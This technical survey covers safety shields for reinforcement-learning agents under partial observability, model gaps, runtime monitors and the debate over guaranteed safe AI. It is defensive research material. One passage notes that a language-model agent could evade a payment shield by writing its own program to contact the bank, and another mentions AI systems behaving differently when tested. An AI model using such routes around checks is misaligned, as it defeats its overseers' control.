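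According to *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013), the problem is undecidable with a probability threshold, even for safety. This means no program can always determine whether some policy keeps the system safe forever with a probability of at least, say, 95%.

Junges and colleagues avoid listing the supports by searching for simple policies, which choose an action from the current observation alone. Their algorithm builds a logical formula requiring that the policy picks at least one action for each observation, that it reaches no unsafe state, and that every state it can reach has a path to the goal. A solver then looks for a policy that satisfies the formula.

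Often no such policy exists, because the agent has to act differently in two places that look the same. In one maze, an agent in either of two side corridors has to go north, and later south in a middle corridor that looks identical. The algorithm first finds a policy that works from the top of the side corridors. It adds this policy to the model as a shortcut, a new action that leads to the goal. The agent then only has to go north in the side corridors and take the shortcut. The algorithm repeats this process until it finds no new winning supports. It may miss some, which makes the shield stricter but not unsafe.

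This algorithm finished on all 12 benchmark models within 15 minutes, including one with 13,021 states and about 3 · 10¹⁷ supports. A standard program that analysed the full model of supports finished on three and ran out of time or memory on the others. Junges and colleagues report that their algorithm found the largest possible winning regions on these benchmarks.

### What the model must contain

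Carr and colleagues combined these shields with deep reinforcement learning and presented the results at AAAI in 2023. They call the designer's model a partial model, because it gives the possible transitions but not their probabilities or the rewards. Let T be the real transition graph and T′ the graph of the partial model. Their Theorems 4 and 5, mentioned earlier, state when a shield for the partial model is also a shield for the real system:

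| Requirement | Condition for every state s and action a |
|---|---|
| Avoid unsafe states and eventually reach a goal (Theorem 4) | T′(s, a) = T(s, a) |
| Only avoid unsafe states (Theorem 5) | T(s, a) ⊆ T′(s, a) |

Theorem 5 holds because extra transitions only enlarge the set of states the program tracks, which still contains the real state. The cart with the broken motor shows why Theorem 4 needs equality.

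The sentence that introduces Theorem 5 states the inclusion backwards. It requires every transition in the partial model to exist in reality, while the formal definition correctly requires every real transition to exist in the partial model. A model in which braking from speed 2 always stops the cart would meet the backwards condition, because all its transitions occur in reality. But its shield would let the cart coast from cell 3 to cell 5 at speed 2, where the real brakes may not stop it in time.

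Both theorems assume that the designer knows which observations are possible in each state, since a faulty sensor model could remove the real state from the support.

### Experiments on six grid worlds

Carr and colleagues tested their shields in six small simulated worlds. In *Obstacle*, an agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each step takes it. In *Refuel*, a rover must not run out of energy. In *Evade* and *Avoid*, the agent has to stay away from other robots, and in *Intercept*, it has to catch one. In *Rocks*, it has to collect a valuable rock but not a dangerous one. The models had between 37 and 5,976 states, and computing each shield took less than three minutes.

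They trained agents with five algorithms: DQN, double DQN, PPO, a discrete version of soft actor-critic, and REINFORCE. They mostly used the default settings of a software library and did not tune them for each world, so the rewards reflect the untuned methods of the time. For REINFORCE, they counted violations over 5,000 training episodes, with at most one per episode, and averaged the counts over the six worlds:

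| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, 63% of the training episodes ended in a violation. In the third setting, the shield was active for only the first 1,000 episodes, and the agent committed all 1,867 of its violations in the remaining 4,000. An agent that always trains with a shield gets little practice at avoiding danger on its own. In the last setting, the shield checked each action with a probability that gradually fell from 1 to 0, so the agent experienced some of the consequences of unsafe actions while it still had help. This prevented most of the violations, but the absolute guarantee ended as soon as the probability fell below 1.

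One episode in *Obstacle* shows why unshielded agents take risks. The agent could not tell which of two columns it was in. Going south would help a lot in one column but could lead to a trap in the other. A trained DQN agent gave "south" the highest expected reward, went south and hit the trap. The shield blocks this action because it is dangerous in one of the possible states.

Carr and colleagues also tried giving an unshielded agent the belief support as an extra input. The agent learned faster but still committed violations, because the support shows where the agent may be but not what its next action may cause. In *Obstacle*, they also gave an unshielded agent the list of actions that a shield would allow, and it still did much worse than a shielded agent that received only the raw observations.

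The shields often helped with learning as well. An agent acting at random in *Obstacle* crashed after about 12 steps on average without a shield. With one, it reached the goal after about 47 steps, so it encountered the reward much more often.

In *Evade*, the shield made little difference. A random policy reached the goal 1% of the time without a shield and only 8% with one. The collisions that the shield prevented were rare even without it, so the shielded and unshielded agents earned similar rewards.

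In *Refuel*, the shield could even lower the reward. It sends the rover back to recharge whenever the rover might run out of energy. Because its movements are uncertain, the rover may need several attempts to get far enough. In very short episodes, the shielded rover never reached the goal, while an unshielded one often did so in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery. The difference disappeared as episodes became longer.

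### When observations rule out too little

A shield based on supports becomes very strict if the observations rule out few states. Suppose the cart's position sensor occasionally reports the wrong half of the track. Both readings are then possible in every state, so no reading removes a state from the support, however rare the errors are.

Neural networks that interpret camera images have this problem, because they may occasionally mistake almost any state for another. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) acknowledge that the shield of Carr and colleagues is sound but find that it can be too conservative to use in such systems. They instead use labelled data to estimate a range for the probability of each perception error. Their shield gives a probabilistic guarantee over a finite number of steps.

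Observations are also scarce when several agents share a space without communicating. Each agent has to consider everything the others may be doing. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give each agent its own shield, which tracks the situations that fit that agent's observations. They tested it on small grids with agents that moved at random. With three agents on a 4-by-4 grid with nine obstacles, almost 97% of the unshielded runs ended in a collision. Neither of their two shields allowed any collisions, but they had different weaknesses:

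| Shield | How far each agent sees | Runs where all agents arrived | Runs where the shield found no safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 cell | 0.6% | 0% |
| Permissive | 1 cell | 25.6% | 41.4% |
| Strict | 2 cells | 0.9% | 0% |
| Permissive | 2 cells | 53.3% | 2.2% |

The strict shield often made the agents stay where they were. Letting the agents see one cell further hardly helped the strict shield, but it allowed the permissive shield to find a safe action in almost every run.

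### Building a shield from smaller parts

The number of supports can grow exponentially with the number of states, so solving several small models may be much faster than solving one large model. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, split a model into regions, such as the four quarters of a maze. Each region's model also includes the outside states that the agent can reach from the region in one step, and the model stops at these border states. A program computes a shield for each region, and at runtime the agent may take only actions that all the regional shields allow.

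The theorem guarantees that no sequence of allowed actions leads to an unsafe state, provided the regions cover all states and starting positions. But it doesn't guarantee that an allowed action always exists. Suppose a designer splits the cart's track between cells 3 and 4. Cell 5 at speed 2 is a border state of the first region and is not itself unsafe, so the first region's shield may let the cart coast there from cell 3. The second region's shield then has no safe action left. To prevent this, the first region's shield must treat dangerous border states as unsafe.

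Some of the reported computation times, with a limit of 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours), were:

| World | States in the full model | Time for a single shield | States in a part | Time for the composed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Obstacle*, 16 by 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 101 | 1,504 s |
| *Obstacle*, 20 by 20 | 401 | over the limit | 145 | 1,605 s |
| *Refuel*, 16 by 16 | 4,609 | over the limit | 1,235 | 860 s |
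| *Evade*, 8 by 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 2,501 | 213 s |
| *Intercept*, 16 by 16 | 49,235 | over the limit | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

The paper claims an improvement of two orders of magnitude in the size of the environment, but these figures show a much smaller one. The largest model that the single-shield method solved has 10,368 states. The largest model of known size that the composed method solved has fewer than five times as many. The paper gives no total for the largest version of *Evade*, which only the composed method solved. The gain could be larger if measured in supports, which the paper doesn't count.

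Agents with composed shields committed no violations. During training, 75% of their runs succeeded, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield and 25% for agents with no shield. The violation counts for unshielded agents, 3,153 and 1,023, match those in the 2023 study, although that study averaged over six worlds and this one used four. These counts therefore add little independent evidence.

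### Shields for online planning

An agent can also plan while it acts instead of learning a policy in advance. A planner called POMCP simulates many possible futures from the current situation, takes the action with the best average result, and plans again after the next observation. It represents the belief as a collection of sample states, called particles.

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) adds shields to this planner in two ways. The first removes unsafe actions from the current choice before the simulations start. The second also checks every action inside the simulations. Each can use either a single shield or one built from parts, which gives four variants.

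To build a shield from parts, the algorithm works backwards from the goal. In a building with several rooms, it first solves the room that contains the goal. In a neighbouring room, it then counts an exit as a goal only if the exit leads to a state already found to be winning. This avoids the problem with dangerous border states, but the resulting shield may be stricter than a single shield for the whole building. In one example, the only safe route out of a room leads back through the previous room. The algorithm doesn't find this route and treats the starting point as losing.

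The program could not compute one shield for the whole task within an hour when the task was rock collecting with about 37,000 states. Building the shield from parts worked even for a rock-collecting task with 1.2 million states. In ten runs on each model, the planner without a shield entered unsafe states on every model, and none of the four shielded variants did.

Checking the simulated actions greatly increased the reward. In a *Refuel* model with 1,081 states, where reaching the goal earned 1,000 points, the planner averaged 934 points when the shield also checked the simulations and −248 when it checked only the next action. Without checks on the simulations, the planner estimated the value of each action partly from futures that the shield would later forbid.

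However, the particles weaken the guarantee because they may not include every possible state. If a state has a probability of 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that none of 10,000 independently drawn particles will be in that state. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this risk for the first variant and recommend a sufficiently large set of particles. The second variant has the same risk because it also checks particles. A support computed from the transition graph would contain every possible state, however unlikely.

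## What happens when the model is incomplete

If a shield's model is missing a transition, the shield can allow an action that ends in an accident, whereas an extra transition only makes the shield stricter than necessary.

A missing transition isn't always harmful, though. Let W′ be the winning region of an incomplete model. The system stays safe as long as every action the shield allows also leads back into W′ in reality, so the only missing transitions that matter are those that lead out of W′ under an allowed action. Suppose the cart's model had no case in which "accelerate" leaves the speed unchanged. If the motor failed to respond, the model would be wrong, but the cart would only be slower than expected and still in W′.

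### Six kinds of gap

Over-approximation protects against some gaps in a model and not against others:

| Gap | Example with the cart | Would extra transitions have covered it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing transition | "Brake" can lower the speed from 2 to 1, but the model contains only the fall to 0 | Yes |
| Omitted variable that affects safety | A low battery weakens the brakes, and the model has no battery | Yes, if each abstract state has the outcomes for every battery level |
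| Unsafe state without the label | The floor of cell 4 has a hole that nobody marked | No |
| Observation mapped to the wrong abstract state | The sensor reports cell 2 when the cart is in cell 5 | No |
| Action outside the model's list | A software update adds the action "boost" | No, unless the model treats it as a move by the environment |
| Event between time steps | A closed gate stands in cell 4, and the cart jumps from cell 3 to cell 5 at speed 2 | Only if the state records what happens during a step |

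A designer can close the first two gaps in advance by including any transition that might be possible. For an omitted variable, the rule for merging states adds these transitions automatically, but it requires the full transition graph. A designer who writes the small model by hand has to know which outcomes the omitted variable makes possible, which is difficult if the variable was left out because nobody knew of any such outcomes.

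Könighofer and colleagues point out that the shield won't protect against reaching an unsafe state if that state isn't marked as unsafe in the model. To guard against this, the designer has to enlarge the set of unsafe states rather than the set of transitions, and count a state as unsafe when in doubt.

If the sensor wrongly reports that the cart is in cell 2, the shield looks up the wrong row of its table, even though that row may be correct for a cart that is in cell 2. Tracking every state consistent with the reading solves this if the sensor model includes the error.

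A pre-shield that lists the allowed actions blocks an unknown action such as "boost", while one that lists the forbidden actions lets it through, because "boost" is on neither list.

### The cart with an empty battery

The 18-state model leaves out the battery on the assumption that it affects neither the motion nor the safety label. Suppose instead that the brakes are electric, and "brake" leaves the speed unchanged when the battery is empty. The battery is empty and the cart is in cell 5 at speed 1, where the shield allows only "brake". The agent brakes, the speed stays at 1, and the cart goes over the edge. The agent obeyed the shield at every step, and the program that computed the shield made no error.

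The obvious repair is to add the missing outcome everywhere, so that "brake" may always fail. This makes the shield safe whatever the battery does, but it also prevents the cart from delivering anything. Every action can now move a rolling cart forward, so the first round of the backward search adds cell 5 at speeds 1 and 2 and cell 4 at speed 2 to the dangerous states. After six rounds, all 12 states with a moving cart are dangerous. In the other six, the shield allows "brake" and "coast" but not "accelerate", so a stationary cart never moves.

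Könighofer and colleagues describe the same dilemma for sensors and actuators that rarely fail. Leaving the failures out is too optimistic, and assuming they always happen is too pessimistic to be useful. They recommend probabilities as a compromise, which suits a brake that fails at random one time in a thousand. But an empty battery isn't random in this way, and the designer can do better by putting some information about the battery back into the model.

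Suppose the cart has a low-battery light, which comes on while the battery still has enough charge for at least two brakings. Only braking uses up this reserve. The model now needs one extra variable with four values, which gives 72 states:

| Warning light | Brakings left for certain | Dangerous states | Allowed pairs of cell, speed and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | two or more | cell 5 at speed 2 | 42 of 54 |
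| On | two | cell 5 at speed 2 | 42 of 54 |
| On | one | speed 2 in every cell | 28 of 54 |
| On | none | speeds 1 and 2 in every cell | 12 of 54 |

With the light off, the shield is the same as the original. The brakes must be certain to work twice after the light comes on, because the first braking at speed 2 may slow the cart only to speed 1. If they were certain to work only once, the shield could not let the cart accelerate to speed 2 even with the light off, because the light might come on during the next step.

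The repaired model contains no probabilities and doesn't need the battery's exact level, but it does depend on the light. If the bulb burns out, the shield reads "off" when it should read "on", and this wrong observation brings back the gap. The repair also required somebody to think of the battery first.

### How the risk grows with time

Some protection remains if the missing transitions rarely occur. A step is unmodelled if the model has no transition for it. Suppose each step is unmodelled with probability at most e, whatever has happened before and whatever the agent does. Then the first step fits the model with probability at least 1 − e. If it does, the second also fits with probability at least 1 − e, and so on, so the first T steps all fit with probability at least (1 − e)ᵀ.

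As long as every step fits, the shield keeps the system in the winning region. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is therefore at most

1 − (1 − e)ᵀ

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) applies the same bound to any policy with a proof that holds relative to a model. With e = 0.001, the bound is about 9.5% for 100 steps and 63% for 1,000 steps. It stays below 1% for 1,000 steps only if e is about 0.00001 or less.

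The derivation doesn't assume that failures are independent. It treats the first unmodelled step as an accident, so it doesn't matter that a battery too empty to brake once is also too empty to brake again. This also makes the bound pessimistic, since many unmodelled steps are harmless. For example, when the brakes fail in cell 0 at speed 1, the cart only rolls into cell 1.

But e has to hold at every step, not just on average. Suppose the battery always lasts for 500 steps and then fails. The first 500 steps would suggest that e is zero, but braking is certain to fail at step 501, so no value of e below 1 is correct. If the model omits a variable that changes slowly, a long record without failures can come just before a failure.

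The condition "whatever the agent does" is just as strict. Suppose cell 5 has an oil patch on which the brakes never work. An early policy delivers to the other cells and brakes in cell 5 only once in 100,000 steps, so the measured rate of unmodelled steps is 0.00001, and the bound over 1,000 steps seems to be 1%. Then the agent learns that deliveries to cell 5 earn the highest reward. On its next trip it goes there, brakes on the oil at speed 1, and goes over the edge. The true e for braking in cell 5 is 1, and the measured rate was low because the early policy rarely went there.

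A shield does not prevent this shift, because it lets the agent go anywhere the model classifies as harmless, and the agent learns to go where the reward is. Estimating e from data therefore requires observations of every relevant state and action, not only those that were common under an earlier policy.

The environment's behaviour can also change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of autonomous cars that drive a million test miles without a failure. If human drivers get used to these cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the test result no longer applies. They recommend assuming such shifts will happen, particularly because powerful AI systems are likely to create new situations themselves.

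### Behaviour outside the abstraction

A shield must still act when the environment does something the model rules out. In the water tank game of Alshiekh and colleagues, such behavior leads to the paradise state, where the agent has already won. In general, a state of their game counts as safe if the specification still holds or if the abstraction has already reached its error state. They prove that the specification can fail only after the abstraction has failed.

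Under this rule, a program that follows the construction literally stops blocking any actions at runtime after a single contradiction. This happens because the shield allows every action that leads to a winning state, and every action in the paradise state leads back to that state.

Suppose the inflow valve leaks and the water rises by a litre while the valve is shut. This isn't dangerous while the tank is half full, but an hour later the agent may open the valve at 98 litres, and the shield won't stop it. A designer can prevent this by restarting the shield from the state that matches the current reading. The limits of 4 and 93 litres then apply again, although a valve that keeps leaking may require an upper limit below 93 litres.

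The cart's shield needs no restart because it looks up the current cell and speed in its table at every step. If the cart is still in the winning region after an unmodelled step, the shield keeps protecting it. If the step takes the cart to a dangerous state, the table has no allowed action.

For such cases, Könighofer and colleagues recommend defining a fallback in advance, either a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or the safest action available. Some actions can be ranked by safety without probabilities. In cell 5 at speed 2, for example, "coast" and "accelerate" certainly send the cart over the edge, while "brake" may still stop it. But a fallback is useless if it depends on the part that failed, so a cart with an empty battery needs a mechanical brake.

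### Monitoring the model

A fallback has to start in time, so many designs include a monitor that compares each observed step with the model. Fulton and Platzer's 2018 method includes one. A monitor can detect a wrong model before an accident only if the first deviation is harmless. If the cart's brakes first fail in cell 1 at speed 1, the cart rolls into cell 2, and a mechanical brake still has room to stop it. If they first fail in cell 5, the cart is already falling when the monitor detects the error.

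A monitor also can't detect anything that the model allows, so over-approximation limits what it can detect. For example, a single brake failure contradicts a model in which the brakes always work, but nothing the brakes do can contradict a model in which they may fail at any time. A designer who uses a loose model for the shield may therefore want a second, tighter model for the monitor.

It is better to check an assumption before the agent relies on it. For autonomous cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that check whether the car is still in the conditions its model was made for. The monitors trigger a backup system when they predict that the car will leave those conditions. The backup system guarantees only a core set of safety rules, such as stopping safely, but its model makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings, so the same error is less likely to make both systems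 fail.

### Several candidate models

Another option, used by Fulton and Platzer (2019), is to keep several models and rule out the wrong ones through observation. The designer supplies a finite set of candidate models, each with a controller and a computer-checked proof that the controller is safe in that model. The agent may take only actions that are safe according to every remaining candidate. After each step, a program discards the candidates that the observation contradicts.

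The system stays safe if one of the candidates is accurate, even if nobody knows in advance which one. Observations never contradict the accurate candidate, so it is never discarded, and every action has to pass its check.

For example, suppose a new cart's brakes always lower the speed by the same amount, but the designer doesn't know whether that amount is 1 or 2. While both candidates remain, the shield allows the same 42 pairs as before. Braking once at speed 2 shows which candidate is right. If the cart stops immediately, the program discards the candidate with the weak brakes. Cell 5 at speed 2 is then no longer dangerous, and the shield allows three more choices in cell 3. A single model with both outcomes would never allow these choices, because it fits either observation.

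The candidate models can come from an initial model. For instance, Fulton's program can add a disturbance to the equations or make a stationary obstacle move in a circle, and it adjusts the controller and the proof to match. It can also derive simple linear equations from recorded data.

A second version of the algorithm prioritizes actions that distinguish between the remaining candidates. It eventually discards every wrong candidate with probability one, provided that in every state some action is safe under all candidates and exposes the wrong one. This condition can fail in the battery example if the candidates are "the brakes work" and "the brakes are dead". Every moving cart is unsafe under the second candidate, so the agent may only stand still. A stationary cart behaves the same under both candidates, so the agent never finds out which is right. It would need a harmless test, such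 as pressing the brakes while a motor pushes against them.

Fulton tested the method on a simulated car following another car. An unknown factor, fixed within each episode, made the car respond to its accelerator more or less strongly than expected. In 1,000 training episodes of up to 100 steps, the car never crashed with the new method but crashed 204 times with the 2018 method. The new method also earned a higher reward. The true model was always among the candidates by design, so the experiment doesn't show how often a designer would think of the right one.

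If no candidate model is accurate, observations may eventually contradict them all. The paper's pseudocode then allows every action, because no models remain to rule any out. This has the same effect as the paradise state. A designer should add a rule that stops the system when no candidates remain.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Könighofer and colleagues end their survey with open challenges, including how to obtain a reliable world model and how to maintain guarantees while the world changes. Dalrymple and colleagues make a much more ambitious proposal that depends on solving the same two problems. They argue that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in very capable AI systems, because testers may miss a failure and a system may behave differently when it recognises a test. They want such systems to come with quantitative guarantees, and call this family of approaches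 guaranteed safe AI.

In the proposal, a world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the model. In a shield with an absolute guarantee, the transition graph is the world model, the unsafe states are the specification, and the program that solves the game is the verifier. The proposal differs in scale, since the position paper's examples include household robots, medical advice and the management of data centres.

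Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include all future effects relevant to the specification, and to over-approximate them if feasible. They suggest that AI systems could write the model and human experts could audit it where engineers can't write it by hand. They recommend modelling human behaviour as a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for each. A safety game takes the same approach by letting the environment choose any possible outcome.

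Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that any proof concerns a greatly simplified picture of the world. For the Mars lander Perseverance, for example, the formal guarantee covered the internal workings of the onboard software, but not the landing or even a short circuit in the computer. He would find the proposal's claims more reasonable if they were limited to rough estimates, like those that structural engineers' models give for the tolerances of buildings and bridges.

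*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) accepts that every guarantee is relative to a model, but argues that the model must be correct and need not be exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will be below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. The paper also cites a table-tennis robot that trained entirely in simulation. Its designers approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to play against people.

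The temperature example describes an over-approximation and supports her point. The robot is weaker evidence because, as Ammann acknowledges, nobody has proved a limit on the error of the springs. A model can be good enough to win games while missing some of the ways a ball can bounce, but an absolute guarantee requires a model that includes every possible bounce.

The main disagreement is whether a model of a complex environment can contain every real transition and still leave the AI system something useful to do. Hatfield-Dodds, another critic whom Ammann answers, called the claim "risible" in the comments on her post. A second commenter asked what a sound over-approximation of human psychology would look like. The model in which "brake" may always fail illustrates the difficulty. Similarly, a model in which people may react to a sentence in any way is certainly sound, but it probably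 leaves a chatbot no option except silence.

Ammann largely concedes this case. She considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do, and recommends it for areas with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds had complained that advocates point to well-understood, closed domains when they discuss feasibility, but to the dangers of advanced AI when they argue that the work is important. Ammann answers that narrow applications can still matter a great deal if they protect critical infrastructure from attacks by people or AI systems.

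One such application is in machines that manufacture DNA. According to Ammann, to show that a virus won't infect people, it is enough to check each of its proteins against every protein on the surface of human cells and show that none lets the virus in. This doesn't require simulating a whole human body. Because the check over-approximates, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. It covers only infection, so a sequence that produces a poison could pass, just as the cart's shield allows driving into a hole that nobody marked.

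Omohundro, a co-author of the position paper, suggests a simpler rule in the same comments, under which the machine makes only sequences from a list that a safety board has approved. The machine then needs no model of biology. The board still has to judge which sequences are harmless, but it can do so before anyone gives an AI system access to the machine.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a system only needs to find one course of action that works to carry out a plan, whereas a model has to include every way things can go wrong to guarantee safety.

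Their stronger reply is that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can check them. This is a reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that the resulting guarantee will be strong.

The two sides also disagree about monitors. Hatfield-Dodds thinks runtime monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. Monitoring is still useful when the guarantee is conditional, because the proof establishes what follows from the model and the monitor checks whether the model still fits. His remark does expose a problem with the word "guaranteed", though. Another commenter, who works on the approach, considers it one imperfect layer of protection among several and so finds the word misleading.

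Dickson also doubts that guarantees can cover more than short periods. Ammann replies that short periods may be enough if the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode whenever nobody can verify the next period in time. She describes a design that lets an advanced controller act only while a simpler backup controller could still bring the system to safety, so a program only has to check a couple of steps ahead. This makes the proof easier, but it doesn't reduce the risk from an incomplete model. With e = 0.001, ten periods of 100 steps have the same total bound as one period of 1,000 steps, about 63%. Short periods reduce this figure only if somebody finds and corrects errors in the model between them.

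### Language-model agents

Some of these ideas also apply to large language model agents that use software tools. Omohundro proposes placing a gatekeeper, which is a kind of post-shield, between such a model and the world. The model may run any computation, but it must supply a proof that each solution meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof, which is much easier than finding it, and lets the solution take effect only if the proof is correct.

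Omohundro expects AI systems to make such proofs easy to produce, but a proof can still only be as good as the specification and the model it refers to. A commenter on Dickson's post, who otherwise favours programs that carry their own proofs, points out that a program can come with a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, but not with a proof that none of its ordinary requests will ever trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. The second proof would need a model of every system the program might reach, including its bugs.

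The same distinction separates rules that are easy to enforce on a language-model agent from rules that are not. "Make no payment without approval" concerns the agent's own actions, so a small automaton can enforce it by tracking which payments somebody has approved, much as the water tank's automaton tracks how long the valve has been open. "Cause no damage on other computers" is harder to enforce because it concerns the consequences of actions, and the model lacks the transitions that an unknown bug makes possible.

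Even the payment rule can fail if the agent can take actions that are missing from the shield's list. Suppose the shield checks every use of a payment tool, but the agent can also write and run its own programs. One of these programs could contact the bank directly. The check has to be at a point that every payment must pass through, such as the network connection or the bank account itself.

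## Learning from data which transitions are possible

If nobody can list the outcomes of an action in advance, an agent can try the action and record what happens. Observing a transition once proves that it is possible, but no amount of data can prove that a transition is impossible. A cart that has stopped all thousand times it braked at speed 2 may still slide the next time. This is a problem for an absolute guarantee, which depends on some transitions being impossible.

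### How many observations are enough

If an outcome has probability p, the chance that it never occurs in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 3/n, this is about e⁻³, or 5%. So if an outcome has not occurred in n trials, its probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 1,000 brakings without a slide, the probability of a slide could still be 0.3%. At that rate, there is about a 95% chance of at least one slide in the next 1,000 brakings.

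This rule applies to an outcome chosen in advance. To cover all outcomes missing from the model, the designer has to finalize the model and then test it on n new trials. If none of the missing outcomes occurs, their total probability is below about 3/n. In the earlier calculation, keeping the risk over 1,000 steps below 1% required an error rate of at most about 0.00001 per step. Confirming that rate for a single state-action pair takes about 300,000 trials with no missing outcome, and the rate has to hold for every pair.

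The task becomes easier if every real transition is known to have at least some minimum probability. If the minimum is 0.01, the chance of missing a given outcome in 299 visits to its state-action pair is at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. If the minimum is 0.001, it takes 2,995 visits to bring that chance below 5%, far fewer than the roughly 380,000 needed to measure a probability of 0.001 to within a tenth of its value.

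To learn a whole graph, the agent must see every possible outcome of every pair, and the chances of missing each one add up. The cart's 54 pairs have at most two outcomes each, so there are at most 108 outcomes in total. The probability of missing at least one is at most 108 · 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 764.

The minimum probability limits how many outcomes a pair can have, even when the exact number is unknown. For example, if every outcome has a probability of at least 0.01, a pair can have at most 100 outcomes, because the probabilities add up to 1. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) uses the same bound on the number of transitions. It also points out that undiscovered states need no separate search, because the agent can only reach them through a transition it hasn't seen yet.

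| What the agent must discover, with 95% confidence | Visits to each pair | Visits in total |
|---|---|---|
| One given outcome | 299 | 299 |
| All outcomes of the cart's 54 pairs, at most two each | 764 | 41,256 |
| The same, if the number of outcomes is unknown | 1,154 | 62,316 |
| All outcomes of the 6,480 pairs in the full model, at most two each | 1,241 | about 8 million |

Leaving out the battery, destination and parcel colour therefore reduces the data the cart needs by a factor of almost 200, provided these variables don't affect its motion.

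### Where the minimum probability comes from

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that no learning algorithm for safety specifications can guarantee a nearly optimal policy, with high confidence, after a number of samples that doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. For example, suppose an agent must choose one of two brakes to use forever. One never slips, and the other slips with probability q. For any fixed number of trials, q can be so small that neither brake will probably slip during them. The agent then has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, it is certain to have an accident eventually.

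*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) proves a similar result for reaching goals. In its proof, only one transition makes progress towards the goal, and the learner can't produce a correct certificate until it has observed that transition. The number of samples needed again depends on the transition's probability, but one observation is enough to show that the transition is possible. Safety instead requires showing that a transition is absent, which no observation can prove.

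Existing methods make different assumptions. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) lists some that need the transition graph and learn only the probabilities, some that need the minimum probability, and one that needs a simulator of the system.

Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, showed that observing a system can rule out unseen transitions with high confidence, even when only the minimum transition probability is known. In their example, a system moves between two states and may have a rare exit, which it would eventually take. If every transition has a probability of at least 0.01, about 500 visits to each state without an exit are enough to conclude with 99% confidence that no exit exists. They consider knowing such a lower bound a light assumption in many realistic cases.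 In chemical reaction systems, for instance, bounds on the reaction rates are typically known, and for a model written in the PRISM language, a program can extract the bound from the model's text.

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) makes the same assumption. It also considers a "grey box" setting, where the number of possible outcomes is known for every state and action. This is especially useful for a shield, because once the agent has seen that many different outcomes, the list is certain to be complete, however small the probabilities are. If the designer knows that "brake" at speed 2 has exactly two outcomes, the agent only has to see each one once.

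Taking the bound from the PRISM text helps with systems that are too large to build in memory, but not with unknown ones, because anyone who has the text can also derive the transitions from it. The minimum-probability assumption is harder to justify for a physical machine that nobody has modelled. A faulty relay, for example, has no lower limit on its probability of failing. In a continuous system, the outcomes may overlap only a tiny corner of a grid cell, so the probability of landing in that cell can be arbitrarily small.

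Merging states also means that a minimum probability that holds for the real system may not hold for the abstract one. Suppose the cart's brakes fail whenever the battery is empty. In the full model, this failure has probability 1 in every state with an empty battery, so it meets the minimum. In the 18-state model, its frequency depends on how often the battery runs out. If somebody charges the cart every night while it collects data, the frequency is zero, and the failure never appears in the 764 visits to each pair.

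### Dynamic shielding

Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, start without any model and build one while the agent trains. Their program repeats three steps:

1. It records the moves of the agent and the environment, together with the results, and arranges them in a tree with one node for every history so far.
2. It merges nodes whose recorded futures are compatible, which turns the tree into a finite automaton.
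3. It solves the safety game on this automaton, gives the agent the new shield and lets training continue.

Merging lets the program generalise. If an action led to a crash after one history, the shield can block that action after another history that seems equivalent, before the agent has tried it there. The standard merging algorithm, RPNI, merges two nodes whenever no record contradicts the merger. Early in training there are few records, so RPNI would merge different situations and the shield would block harmless actions. Waga and colleagues therefore require the two nodes to share a recorded continuation longer than a threshold, which is high while episodes are short and typically falls as training proceeds.

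If the automaton has no transition for some pair of moves, the program adds a transition to an extra state that counts as safe. Without this rule, the shield would block every action the agent hasn't tried, and the agent would never learn anything. The rule treats unknown outcomes as harmless until there is evidence otherwise, unlike an over-approximation, which includes them as possible outcomes.

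The paper's Theorem 13 guarantees safety if the learned automaton abstracts the real system, meaning that every sequence of moves possible in the real system also exists in the automaton and produces the same output there. As before, no transition may be missing. The program cannot determine whether its automaton meets this condition.

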